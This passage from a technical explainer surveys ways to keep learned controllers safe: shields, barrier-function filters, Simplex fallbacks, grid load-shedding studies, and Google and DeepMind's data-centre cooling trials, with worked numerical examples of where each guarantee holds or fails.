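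Results were more mixed for a robot on a grid, which had to visit coloured areas in order while avoiding walls and another moving robot. Only the version that ranked three actions, with no penalty for unsafe proposals, found the best path. Versions that proposed a single action or received penalties found worse ones, although all the shielded robots stayed safe. The details of the replacement method can therefore affect a controller's performance without affecting its safety.

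These results show that a shield need not slow learning down. They are weaker evidence about real plants, because the researchers wrote the simulations and knew how they behaved, and for the grids the shield's model was exact.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee is much stronger than an average budget because it covers every step, including those during training, and lasts indefinitely. But it holds only if the plant behaves as the model allows. If a worn valve lets in 3 litres a second, opening it when the tank holds 93 litres can raise the level to 102 litres.

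The method for computing the shield counts any departure from the model as a win for the controller, because the controller is only required to handle events that the model allows. So once the shield detects a departure, it permits every action. An operator would want the mismatch to raise an alarm and the fallback controller to take over, but engineers would have to add this response themselves.

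The shield's limits also depend on how accurate the gauge is. If the gauge may be wrong by a litre in either direction, a reading of 93 could mean the tank holds 94, so the limit for opening has to drop to 92 and the limit for closing has to rise to 5. Larger errors shrink the learner's range further.

The size of the game is a harder problem. Alshiekh and colleagues' version of the tank has 602 states, including one for failure and one for departures from the model. Two tanks that share a water supply would have roughly 360,000 combined states, and ten would have about 6 × 10²⁷. Engineers can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, as with the heater, but the voltages on a power grid all affect one another. For large networks, it may be more practical to simulate each proposed action just before carrying it out.

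A shield is also designed for the worst case. At 94 litres, the tank overflows only if inflow is at its maximum and outflow is zero for three steps in a row. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, meaning that each blocked action would risk a breach in some plant consistent with the model, but the actual plant may be much less risky. If the largest rise happens in one step out of ten, independently each time, opening the valve at 94 litres causes an overflow once in a thousand attempts. The shield still blocks it, just as it would block an action certain to cause an overflow.

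### Limiting the probability of failure

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) replaces the absolute ban with a limit p on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, which counts late failures as much as early ones. The method first calculates, for each state, a close upper bound on the lowest probability of failure any policy could achieve from there. It then adds the remaining risk allowance to the state and makes the learner divide this allowance among the possible next states.

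Suppose the allowance is 1 percent, and an action has a 90 percent chance of leading to state A and a 10 percent chance of leading to state B. The controller can avoid failure from A, but from B the lowest possible risk is 5 percent. The action therefore carries a risk of at least 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 percent, and the shield permits it. The learner can use the other 0.5 percent to take more risk after A or B. If the lowest risk from B were 20 percent, the action would carry a risk of at least 2 percent, and the learner could choose it only as part of a random mix with safer actions. In the tank, an allowance of 1 percent would permit ten openings at 94 litres over the tank's life.

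The researchers tested the method in six simulated environments, with limits from 0.1 to 5 percent. In one, the controller should keep a data buffer from running empty while using a fast refill rate in no more than half of the steps. The largest is a version of *Pac-Man* with over 100,000 states, even with the coins left out of the safety model. The shielded learner kept to its limit throughout training in every environment. It also earned more reward than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which learned the constraints but did not optimise the reward well in all the tasks.

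The added risk allowance makes the learning problem larger. Training took slightly longer than with unshielded PPO in most environments and much longer in two, where the shortest route crossed dangerous ground and the learner had to find a way around. The method also requires exact transition probabilities for everything that affects safety.

A limit on the probability of ever failing is hard to apply to equipment that runs for decades. If even the best policy has a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each step, it is certain to fail eventually, so no policy can meet a limit below 100 percent. The operator has to set the limit for a fixed period instead. At that rate of failure, a controller that acts every five minutes would reach a 1 percent chance of failure in about five weeks. The *Pac-Man* limit of 1 percent for an episode of up to 1,000 steps would allow the same controller about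 one failure a year.

### When the probabilities are estimates

Operators rarely know exact probabilities, and estimating them from data introduces errors that can make a shield unsafe. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each single estimate with a range. The computer again solves a game, in which an adversary picks the most harmful values within the ranges. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy that the shield permits meets the safety limit. The tests used ranges intended to contain all the true probabilities at once, with 95 percent confidence.

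With less data, the shield blocks more actions that are actually safe. Suppose an engineer tries an action 1,000 times and never sees it fail. If there are 1,000 probabilities to estimate, the range for this action's failure probability extends up to about 1.05 percent, so a shield with a 1 percent limit has to treat the action as too dangerous. After 20,000 trials without a failure, the upper end of the range falls to about 0.05 percent.

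No number of trials can prove that an unseen event is impossible. The engineer therefore has to supply a list of the possible transitions or assume that every possible transition has some minimum probability. Both are difficult for infrastructure, where the worst failures may be ones nobody has thought of.

The researchers compared their robust shields with one that treated estimated probabilities as exact, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. That shield often received good rewards but frequently missed the safety target with a small or moderate number of samples. The robust shields met the target but received lower rewards when samples were few, and in a slippery version of *Pac-Man* the probability ranges were at first too wide to build a shield. With more data, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities.

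These tests support the proof only weakly, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes. A policy that fails in 5 percent of episodes has a 46 percent chance of completing 15 without failing. The samples also came from a simulator, where the researchers could try any action in any state. In a real plant with 600 states, two actions and five-minute steps, collecting 1,000 samples of each state-action pair would take more than eleven years, and many of the trials would be dangerous.

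### Learned dynamics and a fallback controller

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) avoids computing the whole safe set. The method starts with a simple fallback controller and a small region in which that controller is known to keep the system safe indefinitely. The learner may leave this region as long as the fallback controller can bring the system back.

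To check an action, the shield predicts its result and then what would happen if the fallback controller took over for a fixed number of steps. The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted to past measurements that gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty, which is wider where data are scarce. If the predictions, including their margins, stay within the limits and end inside the fallback controller's region, the shield allows the learner's action. Otherwise the fallback controller acts.

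Each check allows a small probability of error, and the guarantee is based on the sum of these probabilities. If the probability is 1 in 10,000 per step, the chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps is at least 90 percent. Even at 1 in 100,000, the sum for a controller that acts every five minutes exceeds 1 over a year, so the bound guarantees nothing for that period. The designer can set a smaller probability without extra computation, whereas checking by simulation would take tens of thousands of trial runs per decision, by Goodall's estimate. But the calculation assumes that forecast errors follow a bell curve, and at such small probabilities the result depends on the far ends of the curve, where there are few data to test that assumption.

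Goodall tested the method on ten control tasks, with five training runs each, and recorded no violations at the end of training. Some occurred early, before there was enough data to estimate the model's uncertainty reliably. Engineers would therefore have to calibrate the model on data from the fallback controller or a simulator before using the shield on a live plant.

Caution hurt performance in some tasks. When a cart had to move at a set speed while balancing a pole, the shielded policy scored 31, compared with 152 for CPO, which kept the pole up in 98 percent of episodes. On a hopping robot, the fallback controller's safe region was so small that the shield overrode the learned policy at every step, though the robot stayed upright and received the full reward for doing so.

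The method still requires prior knowledge, since someone has to design the fallback controller and verify its region. Goodall also notes that the Gaussian process becomes computationally demanding with more than about 20 state variables. A server hall can have hundreds of temperature sensors, so engineers would have to summarise their readings first.

The shield designed by Ascari and colleagues uses neither a plant model nor a fallback controller. Hand-written rules estimate the safety of each step, and a neural network learns from experience how likely a whole manoeuvre is to finish safely. The shield then makes the policy less likely to choose risky manoeuvres. In a simulated city, a network trained alongside the policy cut violations by 83 percent compared with a Lagrangian method, and one trained beforehand brought them close to zero. However, the policy can still choose a dangerous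 manoeuvre. If it is equally likely to choose two manoeuvres before shielding, and their estimated chances of finishing safely are 99 and 11 percent, it will still choose the more dangerous one a tenth of the time with the shield.

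## Correcting actions as they are sent: emergency control of a power grid

A whole power grid has too many states for researchers to compute a shield in advance, so they have looked for ways to correct each action just before it takes effect. One demanding use for these methods is emergency load shedding, in which automatic equipment disconnects some customers within seconds of a fault so that the voltage recovers for everyone else.

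A short circuit lowers the voltage around it. After it clears, motors that slowed down draw heavy current while they speed up again, which can keep the voltage low and cause more equipment to trip. Disconnecting nearby load helps the voltage recover. Utilities mostly leave this to relays that disconnect load in fixed steps when the local voltage falls below a threshold. The relays act quickly, but relays at different substations do not communicate, so they may disconnect more customers than necessary. A learned controller that observes several substations could do better, but it would have to act in tenths of a second, too fast for a person to check its decisions.

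### Two simulated studies of load shedding

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (2020), Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues trained such a controller on a standard simulated grid with 10 generators and 39 connection points, called buses. After a fault clears, the voltage at each bus must return to 80 percent of normal within 0.33 seconds, 90 percent within 0.5 seconds and 95 percent within 1.5 seconds. The controller observes the voltage at four buses and the remaining load at three of them. At each step it can disconnect up to 20 percent of the original load at each of those three, so it can disconnect all of their load in five steps.

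The training method makes random changes to the policy's weights, simulates faults with each version, and moves the weights towards the versions that earned the most reward. The nine scenarios combine three fault locations with three fault durations, one of which is zero. A Lagrange multiplier adds the voltage limits to the reward. The multiplier doubles after a training round with a violation and halves after a round without one.

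The researchers also trained a controller without the multiplier, using a reward that already penalized low voltage. They tested both controllers on a 0.15-second fault at bus 4, one of the training scenarios. Without the multiplier, three of the four buses missed the 90 percent target and two missed the 95 percent target, while all four recovered in time with it. The multiplier also improved recovery after a fault at bus 7, which was not in the training set.

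Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different safety term in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021). For each bus, they subtracted a multiple of 1/(V − limit)² from the reward, where V is the bus's voltage. This penalty grows without bound as the voltage approaches the limit. The new controller met the recovery standard at all four buses after the bus 4 fault, and again did better than the ordinary one after the bus 7 fault.

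Vu and colleagues argue that training keeps the reward from falling to minus infinity, so the voltages will "almost surely" stay within bounds. But the penalty term is infinite only exactly at the limit. It is 1/0.05² = 400 whether the voltage is five percentage points above the limit or five below. A simulated voltage moves in small jumps, so it can cross the limit without landing on it. The limit itself also jumps, from 70 percent to 80 percent after the first 0.33 seconds, so a voltage that stays at 75 percent goes from compliance to breach with no change in the penalty. The rest of the reward still discourages low voltage, which may be why the training worked anyway.

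Both studies rely on two test faults on one simulated grid. Their discussion of the results covers voltage but not the amount of load disconnected, so it is unclear whether the faster recovery required disconnecting more customers. Disconnecting every customer near the fault might also restore the voltage. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) states that barrier penalties tend to make controllers too cautious. More importantly, both methods affect only the training, so in use the trained network's commands would go to the circuit breakers unchecked unless a safety filter were added.

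### Control barrier functions

Many filters rely on a control barrier function, h, which is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For a server hall with a limit of 27 °C, a natural choice is h = 27 − T, where T is the temperature. To qualify, h must allow the plant to satisfy the following condition from every state in the safe set by some permitted action:

h(next) ≥ (1 − α) h(now), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

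In each step the plant may use up at most a fraction α of its remaining margin. If h starts at zero or above and every action meets the condition, h never becomes negative. With α = 1 the plant may reach the limit in one step. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that smaller values make the plant slow down as it approaches the limit.

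The filter then solves a small optimisation problem. From a state s, it looks for the action a that

minimises ‖a − a_proposed‖² subject to h(f(s, a)) ≥ (1 − α) h(s),

where f is the model's forecast of the next state and a must also be within the equipment's range. Suppose the hall is at 26 °C and α is 0.2. Its margin is 1 °C, of which it must keep 0.8, so the next temperature may not exceed 26.2 °C. If the hall would warm by 1 °C without cooling, and each percentage point of cooling power removes 0.02 °C, the filter requires at least 40 percent power. It raises a proposal of 30 percent to 40, and leaves a proposal of 55 percent alone.

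Finding a valid h is the hard part. The function 27 − T is valid only if the cooling can always stop the hall from warming further once it reaches the limit. Otherwise, engineers have to find a function that also excludes states from which the cooling can no longer keep the hall within the limit. This is the same problem as computing the water tank's safe set.

### Heat missing from the model

The filter's forecast also has to be right. Suppose the controller always uses its full allowance, and each step brings 0.1 °C of heat that the model leaves out, perhaps from a blocked air duct. The temperature then follows

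T(next) = T + 0.2 (27 − T) + 0.1.

Starting from 26 °C, the hall exceeds its limit at the fifth step. The temperature stops rising at T = 27.5 °C, where 0.2 (27 − T) = −0.1. There the filter requires a drop of 0.1 °C in each step, but the missing heat cancels it. The filter therefore allows every action while the hall stays 0.5 °C above its limit.

The usual remedy is to add a margin w that covers the largest disturbance, so the forecast must satisfy h(forecast) ≥ (1 − α) h(now) + w. If the temperature is now 26 °C and w = 0.1, the forecast may not exceed 26.1 °C, and the real temperature stays at or below 26.2 °C even with the extra heat.

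| Margin in the filter | Extra heat per step | After 1 step | After 5 steps | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26.20 °C | 26.67 °C | 27.0 °C |
| None | 0.1 °C | 26.30 °C | 27.01 °C | 27.5 °C |
| 0.1 °C | 0.1 °C | 26.20 °C | 26.67 °C | 27.0 °C |
| 0.1 °C | None | 26.10 °C | 26.34 °C | 26.5 °C |

The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the hall can't go above 26.5 °C on ordinary days, when the extra heat is absent, so it loses half a degree of the range that saves electricity. Lowering the limit in the original filter to 26.5 °C would have exactly the same effect.

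Both the breach and the safety margin needed to prevent it equal the disturbance divided by α. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves a general version of this rule for discrete steps. An error in the model thus weakens the guarantee by a calculable amount, whereas the water-tank shield stops working once it detects an event outside its model. A small α therefore isn't always the cautious choice. With α = 0.05, the hall warms more slowly at first but settles at 29 °C if the extra heat continues.

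*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) constructs barrier functions for disturbances with a known maximum size. Someone has to specify that maximum for a real hall. If a failed fan could add 0.3 °C per step, the margin would take up 1.5 °C, and a hall at 26 °C would have to start cooling immediately. The cooling equipment must also be powerful enough to remove the extra heat, whatever the margin.

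If there is no firm maximum, a designer can limit the probability of a breach instead. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) learn both the plant's behaviour and the barrier function from data, and derive a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps. In this bound, the starting margin is multiplied by (1 − α)^K. For a controller with α = 0.2 that acts every five minutes, this factor falls to about 10⁻²⁸ after one day, so the bound puts no useful limit on that probability over a day. They tested the method only in simulation.

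### A correction learned from records

Barrier functions need a forecast, and many plants have no good model to make one. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, had data-centre cooling in mind when they designed a filter that learns its forecast from past data. It assumes that over a single step the action has a roughly linear effect on each measurement with a limit:

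c(next) ≈ c(now) + g(s) · a.

Here c might be a temperature, and g(s) is a list of sensitivities, one for each part of the action. A small neural network estimates them from the current state. If the forecast exceeds the limit C, the filter subtracts λg from the action, where λ = (c + g · a − C) / (g · g). The result is the nearest action that just meets the limit, and computing it takes three lines of code.

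For example, suppose the hall is at 26.8 °C. Raising the water temperature by 1 °C would warm the hall by 0.4 °C in one step, and raising the fan speed by one notch would cool it by 0.2 °C. The controller proposes making the water 1 °C warmer and leaving the fans unchanged, which would bring the hall to 27.2 °C. The excess is 0.2 and g · g is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2, so λ is 1. The filter reduces the increase in water temperature to 0.6 °C and raises the fan speed by 0.2 of a notch, which brings the forecast to 27 °C.

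Dalal and colleagues tested this safety layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship. Each task had walls to avoid, and the learner trained ten times on each. With the layer, there were no violations during training. Penalizing the learner for being near the walls did not prevent violations at any of the six penalty-zone widths the researchers tried. On the spaceship tasks, only the learner with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

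The formula is exact only if no more than one limit matters at a time. That assumption is reasonable for a ball near one wall, but two racks can overheat together, and sending more cold air to one may take it from the other. The filter also predicts only one step ahead, so the researchers gave it tighter limits than the real ones to leave room for inertia. The ball's range was 0 to 1, and the filter started correcting at 0.1 and 0.9.

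The training data are another difficulty, because the network learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, and some episodes ended in violations. An operator would have to use existing records instead, in which staff may have changed few settings. When the researchers held each random action fixed for a whole episode, the forecasts became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well, so a low forecasting error is weak evidence that a filter is safe.

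Yu, Hui and colleagues (2021), in *District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve*, added a safety layer to the controller of a simulated district cooling system, which supplies many buildings with chilled water. Such a system can use up to 100 megawatts and can help a strained grid by cutting its consumption for ten minutes or more. The layer enforces the limits on electrical power, while building temperatures affect only the reward. Offices can tolerate having no firm temperature limit, but a data centre would need firm limits on both power and temperature. On a hot day with a strained grid, both limits might apply at once, which the one-limit formula can't handle.

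### Keeping a safe path open

A filter that looks only one step ahead can approve an action that leaves no safe way back, as with the water-tank valve at 97 litres. A predictive safety filter avoids this by requiring a complete plan for getting back to safety. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe how it works:

1. Search for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one.
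2. Require the forecast to stay within the limits throughout and to end in a terminal safe set, a region where a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely.
3. If there is such a sequence, carry out its first action and search again at the next step.
4. If there isn't, shorten the plan by one step. The rest of the previous plan still leads to the terminal set, where the known controller can take over.

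The search resembles model predictive control, but it minimizes the change to the learner's action instead of the operating cost. The filter needs a plan only from the plant's present state, so engineers don't have to compute the whole set of safe states. To allow for an uncertain model, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits along the plan and guarantee safety with a chosen probability. They demonstrated the filter on a simulated pendulum.

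A disturbance outside the assumed range can leave the plant in a state with no safe plan. The optimisation then has no solution, so the filter provides no action. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a recovery step for this case. It first computes the smallest violation of the limits that any plan can achieve, then chooses the action closest to the learner's proposal among plans that violate the limits no more than that. They prove that, if the limits are slightly tightened, the violation shrinks until a safe plan is available again. The proof assumes no further disturbances during the recovery, and the plant still violates the limits until the recovery is complete.

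Grid emergencies start in this state, because the fault has already pushed the voltage below its limit. A barrier function can still set the pace of recovery. When h is negative, the barrier condition requires the shortfall to shrink by at least a fraction α at each step. Suppose a bus is at 75 percent of its normal voltage, the target is 96 percent, and the controller acts every tenth of a second. With α = 0.25, the voltage must be at least 87 percent after 0.3 seconds, 91 percent after 0.5 seconds and 95.7 percent after 1.5 seconds, which meets the standard in the load-shedding studies. A target of 95 percent would be too low, because the condition never requires the shortfall to reach zero. The filter can enforce this schedule only if some permitted amount of load shedding achieves it.

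### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture switches between controllers instead of correcting individual actions. A decision module monitors the plant while the learned controller runs it. If recovery is at risk, the module hands control to a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified. Engineers call the general practice of supervising an unverified controller this way run-time assurance.

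The decision module must switch to the fallback controller while the plant is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback controller can keep it within its limits. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common technique is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the furthest the plant could move in one time step. Suppose a hall has a limit of 27 °C and can warm by at most 0.1 °C a minute, and the fallback controller needs fifteen minutes to start a chiller. The hall is then recoverable up to 25.5 °C. If the module checks every five minutes, the hall could warm by 0.5 °C between checks, so the module must switch above 25 °C.

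The module can return control to the learned controller once the plant is safe and stable. If it used 25 °C both to take control and to return it, control might pass back and forth every few minutes, so a designer would choose a lower temperature for the return. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) addresses sudden transfers by blending the two controllers' outputs. The blended command needs its own safety check, since a mixture of a safe command and an unsafe one may be unsafe.

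Some systems have an obvious fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system that avoids hitting the ground by using a preset manoeuvre to roll the plane and pull it up. Google's cooling controllers can hand over to ordinary control rules. On a grid, the existing undervoltage relays could serve as the fallback, but they can't undo a decision to disconnect too many customers.

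### How much trust the learned controller still needs

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) states that the Simplex architecture keeps a plant properly controlled even if the advanced controller has bugs. This is true of the safety limits if the recoverable set is correct, the sensors are accurate and the fallback controller works, because the module intervenes whatever the learned controller does. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance verification of the fallback controller with checks during operation. In its simulations of groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

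The claim requires trust in the monitor, the switching rule and the plant model instead of the learned controller. The hall that settled at 27.5 °C shows how a filter can fail even when its logic is correct. The quality of the learned controller still matters because it determines how often the plant depends on the filter. Suppose the filter misses one dangerous action in 10,000. A controller that proposes one such action a year causes a breach about every 10,000 years, while one that proposes a hundred a day causes a breach about every hundred days.

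Training behind a filter can produce the second kind of controller. Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal while a barrier-function filter steered it around an obstacle. The robot learned to reach the goal, but when the researchers removed the filter, it drove through the obstacle, both in simulation and on a real robot. It had never experienced a collision, so its value estimates were high even inside the obstacle. When the researchers instead reduced the filter's influence gradually during training, the robot learned to avoid the obstacle on its own. Operators could use this approach in a simulator, but on a live plant it would remove the protection while the controller was still learning.

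The claim also covers only the limits in the filter. A filter that checks only for low voltage would probably approve disconnecting every customer at a bus, because this raises the voltage. Each transfer to the relays could also disconnect customers unnecessarily, so an operator would want a separate limit on the load shed and a record of how often the filter intervenes.

### Guarantees for larger systems

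Scale has long been the main obstacle to filters with firm guarantees. Wabersich and Zeilinger put the practical limit for computing a full safe set at three or four state variables. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, handled ten on a simulated quadrotor drone flying loops. Like Goodall's shield, their filter starts from a small region where a simple controller is provably safe, and allows only actions from which the system can still return to that region. But they train a separate backup policy to make the return as quickly as possible.

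The backup policy does not need its own safety proof, because the filter checks its path every time. Training it by reinforcement learning makes the recoverable region much larger than a hand-designed controller would. Goodall's hopping robot was limited by a recoverable region that was too small. On the drone and on a lane-keeping task, the method had no safety violations and performed better than every alternative it was compared with. The guarantee holds only if the system's dynamics are known exactly and there are no random disturbances.

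Other recent filters give up part of the guarantee to gain speed or to work without a model. *FAITH* (2026) replaces the optimisation with a neural network that outputs the corrected action, which would help when voltages must recover in a third of a second. Training penalises this network for large corrections and for actions that a second network predicts to be unsafe, so errors in either network can weaken its protection. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a filter without a model and provides a safety certificate, but only for systems with linear dynamics. The filter in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a model that includes its own uncertainty, and needs only a definition of failure and some initial data. Exploring high-dimensional problems is one of its stated limitations.

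These methods have not yet reached the scale of the load-shedding problem. Even without motors, a simple model of the 39-bus grid has twenty state variables, an angle and a speed for each of its ten generators. A fault can also put a line out of service, which changes the equations the filter uses for its forecast. The filter would then need to get the new equations and approve the first disconnection within the same fraction of a second.

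## Google's cooling controllers, 2016 to 2022

A cooling plant responds over minutes, so there is time to check each action and return to ordinary rules if something looks wrong. Google gave learned software control of such plants in stages. In 2016 its staff carried out the software's recommendations. By 2018 the software controlled equipment directly under their supervision, and a related controller later ran the cooling at two sites outside the company.

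### Recommendations that staff carried out

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first system, which Google built with DeepMind, its AI laboratory. The developers trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task, predicted the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the whole building's energy use divided by its computers' energy use. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could check whether a recommendation would break an operating limit.

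Evans and Gao report a 40 percent cut in cooling energy and a 15 percent cut in overhead, which is all the energy that doesn't go to the computers. These figures imply that cooling made up a little over a third of the overhead. In a building with a PUE of 1.12, a 15 percent cut in overhead saves about 1.6 percent of the total electricity. Their evidence is a graph of a typical test day, on which PUE dropped when the recommendations began and rose again when they stopped. Little else would have changed at those moments, so the effect was probably real, but one day can't establish an average. The opening of their post describes the cooling saving as "up to" 40 percent.

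*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains why Google moved from recommendations to autonomous control. Operators had learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but implementing them took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. The controller that followed makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. A person approving that many changes, nearly all harmless, would probably stop examining each one closely, so the human check would have lost much of its value.

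### Direct control and its eight safeguards

The 2018 controller runs in the cloud. Every five minutes it receives a snapshot of the plant, predicts how possible actions would affect future energy use, and sends back the best action that meets its safety constraints. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- The controller estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
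- Two layers of software check the chosen action. The cloud software compares it with limits that the operators have set, and the data centre's own control system then compares it with a separate set.
- The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication.
- Continuous monitoring looks for violations of the safety constraints.
- If the learned controller violates a constraint, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state.
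- The switch is smooth, to prevent sudden changes in the plant.
- Conventional rules remain in place as a fallback controller.
- Operators can take over at any time, and their commands override the software's.

The double check protects the plant from faults in the cloud software, because the local system applies its own limits to whatever it receives. The check can't catch a danger that is missing from both lists. The automatic switch happens only after a violation, so it protects the servers only if the limit is well below the temperature that harms them.

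Google also gave the controller a narrower operating range than it could have, accepting smaller savings in return for safety and reliability. For example, if a plant can supply water at 6 to 14 °C, the operators might let the controller choose only between 8 and 11 °C. Predictions also tend to be more accurate within a range where the plant has often run. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

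Over nine months, the reported improvement rose from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent, while the number of training examples grew from about 12 million to more than 80 million. The measure is the electrical power the plant uses per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to the additional data. One operator said the controller had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling inside the building.

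The improvement was measured against the plants' performance before the learned controller took over, so changes in weather, load or equipment may account for part of it. The 40 percent figure from 2016 used a different baseline, so it is hard to compare with the 30 percent. Gamble and Gao describe the controller as safe and dependable, but they give no count of constraint violations, automatic switches or operator interventions, which an operator elsewhere would need more than the energy savings.

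### How the later controller chose an action

The trials outside Google are documented much more fully. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller called BCOOLER, which DeepMind and Google tested with Trane Technologies, a provider of building-management systems. BCOOLER ran two chiller plants, one supplying cold water to several buildings on a university campus and the other to a commercial complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

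These plants were in some ways harder to control than Google's. The controller had to coordinate several chillers, and demand changed with the number of people in the buildings. The controller set twelve quantities, including water temperatures, flow rates and the numbers of pumps and cooling towers in use. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over five minutes.

There were two kinds of limit. The 59 limits on actions applied to the settings themselves, so the software could guarantee that it met them. The other 24 applied to future measurements, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant, and for these it needed predictions. At each five-minute step, BCOOLER went through the following procedure:

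1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that met all the limits on actions. Most were close to the current settings, to allow fine adjustments, and a few were further away.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the results of each combination over the next 15 minutes. They predicted the average power use and, for each of the 24 measurements, the highest or lowest value it would reach.
3. For each prediction, the software calculated the mean of the ten answers and their standard deviation, a measure of how much the networks disagreed.
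4. It dropped every combination for which the mean plus one standard deviation exceeded an upper limit, and applied the corresponding test to lower limits.
5. In 95 percent of steps, it chose the remaining combination with the lowest value of predicted power plus one standard deviation. In the other 5 percent it explored, choosing at random but favouring combinations with a low value of predicted power minus one standard deviation.

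The ten networks had the same design but started from different random weights and were trained on the data in different orders. Their predictions tend to be similar for situations that are common in the data and to differ for unfamiliar ones, so the test in step 4 is stricter for unfamiliar actions.

As an invented example, suppose that the supply water must stay at or below 7.0 °C and three combinations are left to test.

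| Combination | Predicted peak temperature | Peak plus margin | Predicted power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 ± 0.2 °C | 6.7 °C | 400 ± 5 kW |
| B | 6.6 ± 0.3 °C | 6.9 °C | 402 ± 20 kW |
| C | 6.8 ± 0.4 °C | 7.2 °C | 380 ± 10 kW |

C would use the least power, and its mean prediction is within the limit, but the software drops it because the networks' predictions for it vary too much. In an ordinary step, the software then compares 405 kW for A with 422 kW for B and chooses A. In an exploratory step, it compares 395 kW for A with 382 kW for B and will probably choose B, because B might use much less power and trying it would show whether it does.

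At this rate, the software runs about 14 experiments in a full day of control. Each must pass the same tests as any other action, so the software explores among actions that it already predicts to be safe. This is much less dangerous than unrestricted trial and error, but it depends on the networks' predictions being right.

A margin of one standard deviation is thin. If prediction errors followed a bell curve with the same spread as the ten networks' predictions, an action that only just passed the test would break the limit about 16 percent of the time. The true errors may also be larger than that spread, since networks with the same design and data can share a mistake. Searching 100,000 combinations for the lowest predicted energy use makes this worse, because the search favours combinations whose energy use the networks underestimate. Penalising disagreement reduces this effect only where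 the networks disagree.

Luo and colleagues considered it impossible to guarantee limits on future measurements outright, so BCOOLER meets these limits only if its predictions are correct. The managers could tolerate a small amount of violation, but the team found it very hard to get them to name a penalty for it.

Trane's ordinary rule-based controller ran the plant by default and served as the fallback. BCOOLER took over only when an operator turned a switch. Control returned to the rule-based controller automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action, and either company could also disable BCOOLER by hand. Trane then had to turn the switch again before BCOOLER could resume. The plant's own control system also checked each command and could modify it. This setup is close to the Simplex architecture, except that the automatic switch followed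 a violation instead of preventing one.

### Results of the two trials

In each three-month trial, BCOOLER and the rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran about equally often on every day of the week. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each changeover, when the plant still showed the effects of the previous controller, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. This makes their comparison much more reliable than one with a plant's past performance.

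BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy than the rule-based controllers at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Engineers had tuned those controllers before the trials, so the savings might be larger at an average plant. The savings grew during the trial, possibly because BCOOLER had more data, but the team also fixed software faults, and the autumn weather left more room for improvement.

BCOOLER saved the most energy in cool weather and at low load. On hot days with high demand, the equipment was already running near capacity and the controller had fewer choices. A cooling failure is also most likely to interrupt service on those days, so an operator could leave the hottest days to the ordinary rules and lose relatively little of the savings.

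Luo and colleagues show figures for one trial, in which BCOOLER met the limits on measurements most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. This is encouraging, but some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the team changed those limits during the trial. Matching the rule-based controller's record is also a modest standard when the main consequence of a violation is discomfort. Because the two controllers alternated days, BCOOLER controlled each plant for only about 45 days, which is too short to estimate how often it would cause a rare but serious failure.

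### Writing down the limits

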